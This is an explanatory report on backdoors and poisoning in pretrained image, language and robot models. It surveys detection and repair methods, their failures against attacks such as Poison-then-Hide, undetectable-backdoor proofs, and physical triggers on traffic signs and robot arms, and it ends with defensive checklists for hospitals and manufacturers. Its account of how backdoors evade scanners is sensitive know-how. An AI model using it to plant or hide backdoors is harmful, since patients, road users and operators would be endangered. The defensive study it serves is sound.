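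A hash listed on a model hub doesn't protect users from an intruder who controls the hub, because the intruder could replace both the model and its hash. A signature protects against this if the publisher keeps the signing key elsewhere. The publisher uses a private key to sign the file's hash, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who changes the model can't produce a valid signature for it without the private key.

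The user also has to know which public key belongs to the real publisher. The impostor who copied OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have signed the malicious files with their own key, and the signature would have been valid. The signature would have exposed the fraud only to users who checked whether the key belonged to OpenAI. If an attacker steals a real publisher's key, even that check won't reveal the fraud.

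Records of origin are most useful after someone discovers a problem. If every model came with a reliable list of the models and data behind it, a warning about one base model could reach users of the models built on it, such as customers of Cursor's Composer 2. Nguyen and colleagues recommend linking these records to a machine-readable list of known weaknesses. They also want the common download functions to warn developers who request a flagged model. Many libraries share those functions, so changing a few functions could protect many products.

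## Detecting and removing inherited backdoors

File scanners don't detect backdoors in a model's weights, so a defender who suspects a backdoor has to study how the model responds to altered inputs or look for unusual patterns in the weights. Removing the backdoor means changing the weights, usually without knowing what triggers it.

Most defences assume something about the backdoor, for example that its trigger is small or that it uses its own neurons. They can work well when the assumption holds, but an attacker who knows the assumption can design a backdoor that violates it.

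### Searching for a trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, is a well-known method for detecting backdoors in image classifiers. It assumes that a small pattern can make a backdoored model assign any image to the attacker's class, and that other classes require a much larger change.

For each class *t*, the method searches for a pattern *p* and a mask *m*. The mask gives each pixel a value from 0 (unchanged) to 1 (replaced by the pattern), so the altered image is *x*′ = (1 − *m*)*x* + *mp*. The search minimises

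average error when the correct answer for *x*′ is taken to be *t* + λ‖*m*‖₁

The first term is small when the model puts the altered images in class *t*. The second is the sum of the values in the mask, so minimizing it keeps the pattern small. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The defender then compares the sizes of the masks. Suppose the masks for five classes cover 10, 11, 12, 13 and 2% of the image. The median is 11%, and the median distance from it is 1 percentage point. The 2% mask is 9 points below the median, nine times the typical distance, so its class is suspicious.

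The defender needs some clean images, but not the trigger or the original training data. The method can fail if the trigger covers the whole image faintly or works only on some classes. It also can't identify an outlier when there are only two classes. If the hospital's masks covered 3% and 15%, the median would be 9% and both would be 6 points away, so neither would stand out. The hospital would have to compare its masks with those from a clean model for the same task.

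DECREE tests an encoder before anyone has added classes to it. It searches for a small pattern that gives different images nearly the same features, as the trigger does in attacks such as *BadEncoder*. The version that Jin and colleagues used flags an encoder as suspicious if a pattern covering less than 10% of the image can do this. The hospital could run this test on unlabelled images as soon as it downloads the encoder.

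### Pruning neurons and copying a clean encoder

Fine-Pruning builds on the finding in *BadNets* that some neurons are active only when the trigger is present. The defender runs clean images through the model and measures the average activity of each channel, a group of neurons that detect the same feature across the image. The defender then switches off the least active channels and retrains the model on clean data to recover lost accuracy. In their tests, Jin and colleagues switched off the least active 20% of channels in the later layers. The method can't fully remove a backdoor that uses the same channels as the ordinary task.

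MIMIC trains the suspect encoder to imitate a clean reference encoder. It compares the two encoders' final features and where in the image their layers respond, giving more weight to layers that share more information with the final features. It doesn't need class labels. A user who already has a clean encoder of the same quality could use it instead of repairing the suspect one. Otherwise, the reference could be a pruned copy of the suspect encoder, but that copy may still contain part of the backdoor.

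### Results against Poison-then-Hide

Jin and colleagues tested seven defences against Poison-then-Hide, their backdoor that stays inactive until the user fine-tunes the model. They used models adapted to aerial photographs.

Neural Cleanse flagged none of ten clean models, none of five backdoored models before fine-tuning, and one of those five afterwards. In that one model, the attacker's class was not among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious, so an investigator would have examined the wrong classes. DECREE flagged no models. Both methods look for a small pattern, but this trigger is faint and covers the entire image.

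The repair methods seemed to work better at first, but most of the improvement disappeared with further training.

| Defence | Applied to | Attack success after repair | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Published encoder | 0.2% | 60% |
| Fine-Pruning | Fine-tuned model | 20% | 48% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | Published encoder | 0.3% | 20% |
| MIMIC, clean reference | Fine-tuned model | 0.3% | 7% |
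| MIMIC, pruned reference | Published encoder | 4% | 47% |
| MIMIC, pruned reference | Fine-tuned model | 3% | 25% |

*Without a defence, the attack succeeded 87% of the time after fine-tuning.*

Pruning the fine-tuned model also reduced its clean accuracy from 93% to 62%. Further training restored the accuracy to 92% but also restored much of the backdoor. A hospital that tested for the trigger only before this training would have underestimated the danger.

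MARTINI, which reconstructs a trigger and trains the model to ignore it, did worse. Clean accuracy fell to 62%, and the real trigger still worked almost every time. Jin and colleagues say they applied MARTINI to a fine-tuned model, but the starting figures match those of the attacker's model before the backdoor was hidden, so the test may not show how MARTINI would perform on a user's model.

DeDe is designed to reject triggered images while the product is in use. With ResNet50, it reduced attack success from 87% to 18%, but mainly by rejecting most images, including 79% of ordinary ones. Among the triggered images it accepted, the attack succeeded 96% of the time.

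CLIP-Inspector was the exception, flagging all five backdoored CLIP models. Its repair reduced attack success to about 2%, roughly what guessing among 45 classes would give, and left clean accuracy at 95%. It works only on CLIP, and Jin and colleagues don't report how often it flags clean CLIP models or whether the backdoor returns after further fine-tuning.

### Starting from trusted data

When both the encoder and the training data are suspect, a defender may have no clean material with which to run these methods. In *Secure Transfer Learning*, Zhang and colleagues address this problem with T-Core. It puts into practice their advice to start from a small set of trusted images:

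1. Within each class, group the images by their features at several layers. Keep only images that are in the largest group at every layer, then select the 1% whose nearest neighbours change least between layers.
2. Train the final layers on the full dataset while also giving them wrong labels for the trusted images. This disrupts what they learn about clean images more than what they learn about the trigger. The remaining images with the largest errors are therefore probably clean, and they join the trusted set until it holds about a fifth of the data.
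3. Adjust a small part of the encoder so that it does badly on the full dataset, then find which channels help it recover on the trusted images. Keep the most helpful 90% and reset the others to random values.
4. Train the final layers and the reset channels on the trusted images. Gradually add more images that seem clean, stopping at 90% of the dataset.

The first step assumes that less than half of each class is poisoned. In 212 of 225 tests, none of the images it selected were poisoned.

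Zhang and colleagues tested T-Core against five attacks that poison encoders and seven that poison datasets. The attack success rate always fell below 10% when either the encoder or the dataset was poisoned, and when both were poisoned with the same trigger.

| Poisoned part | New task | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | German traffic signs | 81% → 91% | 99.6% → 3.9% |
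| Encoder | STL-10 photographs | 77% → 55% | 98.5% → 4.3% |
| Dataset | Ten ImageNet classes | 85% → 80% | 93% → 4% |
| Both, same trigger | German traffic signs | 78% → 92% | over 99% → under 0.1% |
| Both, same trigger | STL-10 photographs | 77% → 66% | 100% → about 1% |

*Selected results, without and with T-Core. The encoder attack in this table is BadEncoder.*

Accuracy improved on traffic signs because T-Core also retrained part of the encoder for the new task. It fell sharply on STL-10, which has only 5,000 training images. A hospital with a few thousand slides might see a similar drop in accuracy.

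Older repair methods did much worse when they could change only the final layers. When one of them, FT-SAM, was applied using a clean tenth of the traffic sign data, accuracy fell from 82% to 22% and the attack still succeeded 21% of the time. With the same data, the last stage of T-Core kept accuracy at 79% and reduced attack success to 4%.

T-Core needs fairly little time and memory, taking about 18 minutes and 5 gigabytes of GPU memory on 50,000 small photographs. However, the results depend on when it stops adding images to its trusted set. With one trigger, attack success was 6% when it stopped at 90% of the data, but 79% when it stopped at 95%, because 88 poisoned images had entered the set. Zhang and colleagues recommend tuning this limit carefully, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success to guide the tuning.

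An attacker who knows how T-Core works can also weaken it. Zhang and colleagues designed triggers that made poisoned images look typical of their class at several layers. Attack success stayed at 21% or less with fainter triggers but reached 93% with the strongest. They did not test backdoors that fine-tuning activates, and Jin and colleagues did not test T-Core, so whether T-Core would stop Poison-then-Hide is unknown.

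### What the TrojAI programme found

The largest public test of backdoor detectors was TrojAI, a programme that began work in 2020 under IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers tested them on models the teams had not seen. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*.

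The teams mostly settled on two approaches. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical differences between the weights of clean and backdoored models. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when the defender has many similar models for comparison. *Trigger inversion*, the method Neural Cleanse uses, searches for an input pattern that activates the backdoor. It takes more computing but remained more effective as models grew. In 15 of the 17 rounds for which Reese and colleagues list trigger inversion results, the best detector had an AUROC above 0.9.

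Many detectors were tuned to the models in a particular round and did worse on models trained with other settings. A hospital with one suspect encoder would rarely have hundreds of labelled examples for tuning a detector.

Weaker backdoors can also be harder to find. The 2024 language model round included only backdoored models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time, and the best four detectors separated these from clean models perfectly. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, some of those detectors did much worse, and one did little better than guessing. The detectors in an earlier question-answering round were less affected, with a median drop in AUROC of less than 0.05.

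Some false alarms came from accidental shortcuts, like the link between ink marks and cancer mentioned earlier, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut, so the alarm may point to a real weakness even if nobody tampered with the model.

TrojAI also tested ways to repair backdoored models. One method was trained on 288 traffic sign classifiers, half of them backdoored, to correct a model's internal activity. It reduced attack success to 7% and kept accuracy on ordinary images at 96%. Simple pruning left attack success at 24% and lowered the accuracy of clean models to 51%. Reese and colleagues still call complete removal an unsolved problem, because a defender can't be certain that no part of the backdoor remains.

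### Scanning language models

Trigger inversion is harder for language models because an attacker can train one to produce almost any text, whereas a classifier with ten classes has only ten possible targets. Reese and colleagues conclude that today's large language models make traditional detection obsolete. The perfect scores in the 2024 round don't contradict this, since TrojAI did not cover agents, or models with more than about 7 billion weights.

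In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft presented a scanner for open-weight language models in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The company's summary, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), describes three signs of a backdoor:

- The trigger changes the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each part of the prompt affects the next word. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The output also becomes much more predictable if the backdoor produces a fixed response.
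- The model has memorised some of the examples that planted the backdoor, and certain prompts can make it repeat them.
- Incomplete or altered versions of the trigger often work too.

The scanner prompts the model to repeat memorised text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how strongly they show these signs. It needs the weights, but no training and no knowledge of what the backdoor does. Because partial triggers often work, it may not need to recover the exact phrase. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could set off a backdoor.

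According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in most of the six models tested with a backdoor whose output varies, in this case insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Microsoft warns that the scanner may miss some kinds of backdoor and recommends combining it with other defences.

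A later experiment suggests that the scanner may struggle when the trigger is a subject or an attitude instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. The researchers were testing whether the model would reveal its training examples and did not run the whole scanner.

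Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew what the backdoor did. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

A defender can also monitor a model's internal activity for signs that a backdoor is active. In TrojAI's language models, simple classifiers trained on this activity had an average AUROC of 0.998 when the attacker's text always came straight after the trigger in training. The average fell to 0.865 when the text could appear anywhere after the trigger. Such monitoring may catch an attack as it happens, but it doesn't show in advance that a model is clean.

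Finding where a model represents a backdoor's trigger doesn't necessarily make the backdoor removable. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria studied models that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't control the switch, while removing certain other features could suppress it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites evidence that targeted latent adversarial training improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even when the trigger was unknown. This method alters a model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway.

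### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors can't solve the problem completely. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, that some backdoors are impossible to detect efficiently if certain standard assumptions in cryptography are true. For these backdoors, every test that runs in a practical amount of time satisfies

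| P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags a clean model) | ≈ 0

A useful detector might flag 90% of backdoored models and 1% of clean ones, a difference of 89 percentage points. If the backdoor is undetectable, the difference is so close to zero that the detector is no better than guessing.

One version of the theorem applies to any classifier, but only when the tester can submit inputs and see the answers without examining the weights. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist. The attacker adds a hidden check that makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a valid signature made with the attacker's private key. Finding such an input without the key would require forging a signature. Someone who could read the weights might still find the check.

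The other version holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. It covers simpler models in which the first layer is random and only the last layer is trained. The attacker chooses first-layer weights that look random but contain a hidden pattern. The proof assumes that no one can efficiently solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some modern encryption relies on the same assumption.

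The theorem rules out an efficient detector that is guaranteed to find every backdoor. It doesn't show that ordinary backdoors are undetectable. The version in which the detector has full access to the weights doesn't apply to a ResNet50 or a language model trained in the usual way.

In 2024 Goldwasser and another group of colleagues showed that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The method depends on the correct answers following a simple mathematical rule. Suppose the correct answer is *f*(*x*) = 3*x*, but a backdoored model answers 0 when *x* = 7. For any number *r*,

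*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

The defender never asks the model about 7. With *r* = 10, the model gives 51 for 17 and 30 for 10, and the difference is the correct answer, 21. If the model is right on most inputs, repeating this with several random values of *r* and taking the median makes an error unlikely.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved results of this kind for answers close to linear or polynomial functions, and for some functions with a simple description in terms of waves. Nobody has shown that tumour labels follow such a rule, so the hospital can't rely on this method. But the results show that a backdoor may be removable even if it is provably undetectable.

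### False alarms when backdoors are rare

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if few models have backdoors. If a hub had 3.27 million models, 300 of them backdoored, a detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones would flag 270 backdoored models and about 32,700 clean ones. The figure of 300 is invented because nobody knows the real number.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
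|---|---|---|
| 300 backdoored models | 270 | 30 |
| 3,269,700 clean models | 32,697 | 3,237,003 |

Only 270 of the 32,967 alerts are correct, or about 1 in 122. For even half of the alerts to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 clean model in 12,000.

A second detector with the same error rates would reduce the alerts to 243 correct and 327 false ones if its mistakes were independent of the first detector's. The mistakes often won't be independent, because a natural trojan could set off both detectors.

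Current tests are much too small to establish such low false-alarm rates. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but a detector with a 20% false-alarm rate would do the same about 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would require testing about 300 clean models without a false alarm. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports another small test, in which a scanner identified all three backdoored models but also flagged all five clean ones as suspicious.

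Detectors that check each input have the same problem. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) tested one that caught all 500 triggered prompts in one task but also flagged 2.6% of ordinary prompts. At that rate, a product with 10,000 ordinary requests a day would have 260 false alarms.

Scanning is more practical for a short list of important models. If a hub tested its 200 most popular models with a 1% false-alarm rate, it would expect about two false alarms, few enough for experts to investigate. A hospital choosing among several good encoders could reject one that the scan flagged, without proving that it had a backdoor.

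### A practical order of checks

A hospital could combine these methods in the following order:

1. Check the model's origin, signature and file format before loading it.
2. Set aside some slides that its own staff collected and labelled. Many of the tests and repairs need clean data.
3. Scan the downloaded model with a detector made for its type, such as DECREE for an image encoder or Microsoft's scanner for a language model. If it raises an alert, choose another base model where possible, since repairs are unreliable.
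4. Clean the training data if it came from outside, or use a method such as T-Core if the encoder is also suspect. Measure how much accuracy this costs.
5. Adapt the model, then test it again. For a tumour classifier, search for small patterns that change "tumour" to "no tumour", and compare them with those found in a classifier built on a different base model.
6. If the hospital repairs the model, fine-tune it again on clean data before judging the repair, because the backdoor may return.
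7. Repeat the tests after every later round of training, and after compressing the model or changing its weights in any other way.

The hospital can also use the harmless test backdoors described earlier to check that its detector works on the kind of model it uses. Running the detector on several models from trusted sources would roughly show its false-alarm rate.

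## How the risks differ in medicine, vehicles and other safety-critical uses

A weakness inherited from a base model matters more when the product guides treatment or controls a machine. If a spam filter lets through an unwanted message, the user deletes it. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres every second, so a driver may have no time to react if the software misses a pedestrian.

Developers in these fields also depend heavily on other people's models because labelled data is scarce. Pathologists have to label tissue slides, and someone often has to guide a robot arm through a task many times to produce training examples. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that clinical researchers often adapt published language models, some trained on patient records, because pretraining takes so much computing power.

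For a car or a robot, the trigger can be an ordinary object in front of the camera, so the attacker doesn't need access to the machine's computer. Cars and robots may also stay in use for ten years or more, while interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks. Researchers may find a flaw in the base model long after its developer has stopped supporting it, and the manufacturer may need a regulator's approval before installing a retrained version.

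Other factors reduce the risk. A hospital scanner takes images under controlled conditions, a doctor can check the result, and a car can compare its camera images with its radar readings.

### Medical falsehoods in training text

Poisoned medical text can harm patients without any trigger. In January 2025, *Nature Medicine* published a study of this by Daniel Alber and colleagues, a team led from the New York hospital system NYU Langone. They replaced a small part of a public pretraining dataset with false medical articles, trained language models on it and had people with medical training judge the models' answers.

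Amplyfi's *Data Poisoning the Silent Threat to Medical Market Intelligence and LLMs* (2025) reports that the smallest dose was 0.001% of the training data. For the largest model, this meant 1 million tokens out of 100 billion, or about 2,000 anti-vaccine articles, which cost $5 to generate. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%. Zhang, Rando and colleagues had used the same dose to plant their gibberish backdoor, but false medical claims can affect anyone who asks about the subject.

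It is unclear how many articles an attacker would need to poison a much larger model. About 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of several sizes, but false claims about vaccines compete with much accurate text on the subject, so the number needed may grow with the dataset.

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on common medical benchmarks. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* concludes that benchmark scores can't be the main evidence of safety. If 5 questions in a 1,000-question exam concern the poisoned subject, a model that gets all 5 wrong loses only half a percentage point.

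Alber and colleagues proposed checking answers against a *knowledge graph*, a database of accepted relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. Software extracts the medical claims from an answer and flags any that the database doesn't support. In their tests it caught 91.9% of harmful content, though about one flag in five was a false alarm. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs* points out that such a check is independent of the language model. It can also catch ordinary errors, and a hospital can use it without knowing whether anyone poisoned the model. But it may wrongly flag a treatment too new to be in the database, and it can't easily detect when an answer omits an important warning.

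An attacker with access to a model's weights can insert false medical facts by changing the weights directly, without poisoning any text. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) did this by changing about 1% of a model's weights, and the false facts also affected its answers to related questions. Filtering the training data would not prevent this attack, but checking the model's answers might catch it.

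For many hospital systems that use a language model to search documents or carry out tasks, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* considers hidden instructions in web pages or clinical notes a more pressing problem than data poisoning. An attacker can plant these instructions after the hospital has finished all its tests.

### Backdoors that move between medical image models

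Hospitals can adapt some image models by sharing a very small file. In *prompt learning* for models such as CLIP, the user leaves the model unchanged and trains a short list of numbers that replaces the general wording of the class descriptions. The file containing these numbers is easy to publish and reuse, and it can contain a backdoor even if the model is clean.

*BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a backdoor still works when someone moves the learned prompt and its trigger to another medical model. The study used two models for chest X-rays, MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP, and two for tissue images, PLIP and QuiltNet. Before the move, the trigger caused the models to assign between 82% and 100% of images from other classes to the attacker's class.

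Backdoors made for MedCLIP lost less than 10 percentage points of their success rate on BioMedCLIP, but those made for BioMedCLIP became much weaker on MedCLIP. Between PLIP and QuiltNet, the results depended more on the images than on which model the backdoor was made for. On one collection of digestive tissue images, the backdoor kept nearly all its strength, but the transferred prompt was much less accurate on ordinary images. A hospital would probably notice that and reject the prompt. The danger is greatest when a transferred prompt keeps both its backdoor and its accuracy on ordinary images.

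Khan and colleagues also designed a repair. It trains a new prompt on a small set of clean images while pushing its class descriptions away from those of the suspect prompt. It minimises

classification error on clean images − average squared distance between the new and suspect class descriptions

The repair works without knowledge of the trigger and leaves the base model unchanged.

| Model and images | Clean accuracy | Triggered images in the attacker's class |
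|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 81% → 83% | 99.6% → 5% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID-19 X-rays | 84% → 83% | 100% → 54% |
| PLIP, colorectal tissue | 88% → 94% | 98% → 21% |
| QuiltNet, colorectal tissue | 89% → 96% | 96% → 67% |

*Before and after the repair.*

The repaired QuiltNet was the most accurate of these four models on ordinary images, but the trigger still worked two-thirds of the time. A hospital would be safer training its own prompt instead of using the suspect one, since 32 images per class were enough to train a prompt in these experiments.

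The trigger in these tests was a change to the digital image, so an attacker would need access to the scanner, the archive or the connection between them. Poison-then-Hide would probably require the same access. Its trigger made the model classify 72% of tumour images as "no tumour" in a test on images from a hospital not used for fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues chose this error as the target because a missed diagnosis can delay treatment. Hospitals can make both attacks harder by restricting who can alter images and digitally signing each image at the scanner.

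### Driving software tested on real scenes

Nobody can keep road users away from a car's cameras in this way. Several teams have tested backdoors in driving software using photographs and videos of real objects, but none of the tests described here had a backdoored model drive a car on a road.

In *FIGhost*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in two object detectors and two models that answer questions about images. The trigger was a mark on a traffic sign in ink visible only under ultraviolet light, so an attacker can turn it on for a few seconds as a particular car approaches. Depending on the version of the attack, the lit mark was meant to hide a sign, make a blank sign look valid or make any sign look like a stop sign.

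On 104 phone photographs taken from 5 metres away, the attack worked at least 94% of the time for every model and attack goal. The detectors' accuracy on clean images fell by an average of only 0.14%. Success dropped sharply when the camera was more than 20 metres away. A car at 50 km/h covers the last 20 metres in 1.4 seconds, and before that it may already have read the sign correctly several times. Still photographs can't show whether its software would act on the earlier readings or the last one.

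Lane detection was harder to attack outside the laboratory. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, Liao, Cao and colleagues (2025) poisoned training images so that an object such as a traffic cone would make the model place the lane markings too far to one side. In the main tests, which used a patch of mud as the trigger, the attack moved 74% of lane points to roughly where the attacker wanted them. It moved 57% in 100 photographs of real cones on four closed roads.

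Training the poisoned model on clean data for 50 more rounds reduced the attack's success rate on the benchmark only from 74% to 64%. Switching off most of the neurons in the last convolutional layer cut it to 16%, but the model then located only 21% of lane points correctly on ordinary images. Liao and colleagues asked a general vision-language model to look for anything strange in 100 poisoned images. It flagged 6% of the cones and 3% of the mud patches, which is unsurprising because both are common on roads.

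In *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025), the trigger is the position of one object relative to another, such as an umbrella held over a person's head. The attacker only has to change the labels on training pictures that already show this arrangement, which a dishonest labelling company could do. The trained detector then fails to detect the person or identifies them as a stop sign.

The attack worked more than 95% of the time on nine phone videos with different people, umbrellas, distances and lighting. The videos contain 17,100 frames, but at 60 frames per second they last less than five minutes in total. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they provide much less evidence than 17,100 separate scenes would.

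Other studies have tested attacks on software that plans a car's movements, but only with recordings or in simulation. *BadDreamer* (2026) attacks a *world model*, which predicts what the camera will see next. When a rider in yellow appears, the model predicts a clear road, and the planning software doesn't steer away. The tests used recorded clips from a front camera, so the car's choices could not change what happened next. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) uses the movements of several nearby vehicles as the trigger and tests the attack in simulation. Both studies show possible faults in planning software, but neither measures how often a real car would crash.

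### Tests on robot arms

The physical evidence is better for robots because researchers can safely let a backdoored model control a small arm. The models used, called *vision-language-action models*, turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, planted a backdoor in a base model before the user fine-tuned it. They measured how much each part of the model changes during ordinary fine-tuning. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than those that produce the movements, so they put the backdoor in the stable parts. After clean fine-tuning in simulation, the backdoor's success rate was 95%, compared with 42% when it was spread across the whole model and 11% when it was in the parts that change most.

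They then used a real arm, with a blue mug as the trigger.

| Task | Clean model, no mug | Backdoored model, no mug | Backdoored model, mug in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knock an object over | 46% | 44% | 8% |
| Cover an object with a towel | 24% | 23% | 6% |
| Put an object in a box | 18% | 18% | 2% |

*Share of attempts in which the robot completed the task.*

Zhou and colleagues report an attack success rate of 79.8% for these tests. They calculate it as

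(1 − *T*/*T*<sub>clean</sub>) × (*N*/*N*<sub>clean</sub>)

where *T* is the share of tasks the backdoored model completes with the trigger, *N* is its share without the trigger, and the other two values are for a clean model. For knocking an object over, the clean model completed 45% of attempts with the mug in view, so the result is (1 − 8/45) × (44/46) = 79%.

This rate measures lost ability, so it doesn't mean the robot acted dangerously 80% of the time. Even the clean model completed only 29% of tasks on average, which is far too unreliable for most real work. But the drop from 28% to 5% when the mug appeared is strong evidence that a backdoor in a base model can survive clean fine-tuning and affect a physical machine.

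A user might weaken this backdoor by deliberately training the stable parts more. Zhou and colleagues instead tested resetting up to 20% of the model's parts, and the attack still succeeded 90% of the time in simulation. They suggest that defenders look for parts that change unusually little during fine-tuning. That could produce many false alarms, because these parts hardly change in clean models either.

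In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) poisoned the fine-tuning data instead of the base model. One backdoor made the robot perform a whole task chosen by the attacker, such as putting food in the bin, when it saw a blue cube and the instruction contained a special word. This worked in 50% of trials on a real arm, and the same models completed 60% of ordinary tasks on that arm. A second backdoor, which made the arm open its gripper, worked in 20% of trials.

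They also tried an attack that used a printed pattern instead of a backdoor, and report a 42.5% success rate. That figure counts every failed task as a success for the attacker. Since a similar robot already failed about 40% of its ordinary tasks, the pattern may have had little effect.

*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) also includes a demonstration on a real robot arm, but the researchers scripted the arm's movements to show what the attack is meant to do. They leave measurements with a poisoned model for future work.

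| Attack | Simulation or benchmark | Physical test |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, traffic signs | – | 94–100%, photographs |
| Zhao and colleagues, people with umbrellas | – | over 95%, videos |
| Liao and colleagues, lane markings | 74% | 57%, photographs |
| Zhou and colleagues, robot base model | 95% | 80%, robot arm |
| Li and colleagues, opened gripper | 94% | 20%, robot arm |
| Li and colleagues, chosen task | 48% | 50%, robot arm |

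*Each study defines success differently, so the rows are not comparable with each other. The last two rows are for the same robot model.*

Simulation results therefore do not reliably predict what a real machine will do. The two backdoors in the last rows came from the same team and ran on the same kind of robot arm, but one lost most of its effect outside the simulator and the other lost none.

### Why ordinary testing falls short

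Suppose a manufacturer runs *n* independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

This limit applies only to inputs like those in the tests. Suppose a backdoor's trigger occurs naturally in 1 of every 10 million images. The chance that it appears at least once in 100,000 test images is

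1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)<sup>100,000</sup> ≈ 1%

The manufacturer would need about 30 million images for a 95% chance of seeing the failure, and a single failure among so many would probably look like an ordinary mistake.

A trigger this rare can still matter in a large fleet. If 10,000 cars each pass through 1,000 different scenes a day, one of them will encounter it by chance about once a day. An attacker could also place the right object beside a busy road, where every passing car would encounter it, so the trigger's natural frequency is a poor measure of the risk.

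A common trigger is easier to find if testers look at the right results. In the dataset that Zhao and colleagues used, about 1.5% of training images showed a person under an umbrella in the required position. A test set of 5,000 similar images would contain about 75 such images. If the detector failed on all 75, its overall error rate would rise by only 1.5 percentage points, which a manufacturer might accept. A separate score for people with umbrellas would reveal the problem.

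That check works only if the test labels are correct. If the dishonest company that labelled the training images also labels the test images, its wrong labels will match the detector's mistakes, and the backdoored model will appear to work. Manufacturers should have someone else label at least part of the test data.

They can also place unusual objects in test scenes and compare the model with one built on a different base. Such tests may find triggers that ordinary driving never would, but there are too many possible objects, positions and movements to try them all. The results apply only to the version tested, so a product that learns from new data every month would need retesting each time.

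### Safeguards around the model

Because testing can't rule out a backdoor, a safe product has to limit the harm that a wrong output can do. This also protects people from ordinary mistakes, which are far more common than attacks.

A second sensor helps if the trigger doesn't affect it. If a camera system and a radar system each miss 1 pedestrian in 100, and their mistakes are independent, they will both miss the same pedestrian only 1 time in 10,000. But two cameras whose software uses the same backdoored encoder can both fail whenever the trigger appears. Safety engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Buying the two systems from different companies may not prevent it, since both companies may have downloaded the same base model.

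The second source also has to contain the relevant information. Radar can detect a pedestrian whom the camera misses, but it can't read a speed limit. For that, a car can check the camera against a stored map and keep to the lower limit if the two disagree, although it should not brake hard for a stop sign that appears only in the camera image. *BadDreamer* and the photographic tests of signs and lanes all involve attacks on cameras alone, so they don't show how often an attack would succeed against a car that combines several sensors.

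In a hospital, how well human review protects against a backdoored model depends on when the pathologist sees the slide. If a pathologist examines every slide before seeing the model's answer, a backdoor that hides tumours has little effect. If the model only decides which slides the pathologist sees first, the backdoor can delay a diagnosis. If the hospital uses the model to remove slides that seem healthy, nobody may ever look at the tumour. The hospital can reduce this risk by sending a random sample of the removed slides to a pathologist. Reviewing 5% of them would probably reveal frequent mistakes, but it would miss a single attacked slide 95% of the time.

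For robots, physical limits are more dependable than instructions. When Li and colleagues instructed a robot model to perform only normal tasks, their attack's success rate fell from 75% to zero in simulation, but the robot also stopped completing ordinary tasks. An arm that can move only slowly and with little force remains fairly safe whatever commands the model outputs. An arm that stops when a simple light barrier detects a person is also fairly safe, as long as the barrier doesn't rely on the same model.

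Manufacturers of long-lived products also need a plan for withdrawing a model. They should record which base model each product uses and keep an older version or a simpler mode ready. In a car, the simpler mode might turn off lane keeping but leave the ordinary brakes and steering unchanged.

### What the rules ask about pretrained components

Regulators and standards bodies have started to cover models that a manufacturer didn't train itself. None of the four sets of rules below requires the manufacturer to prove that a base model has no backdoor, which nobody can currently do.

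| Rules | Legal status | Evidence about a base model from outside |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law for high-risk systems | Suitable measures against poisoned data and poisoned pretrained components |
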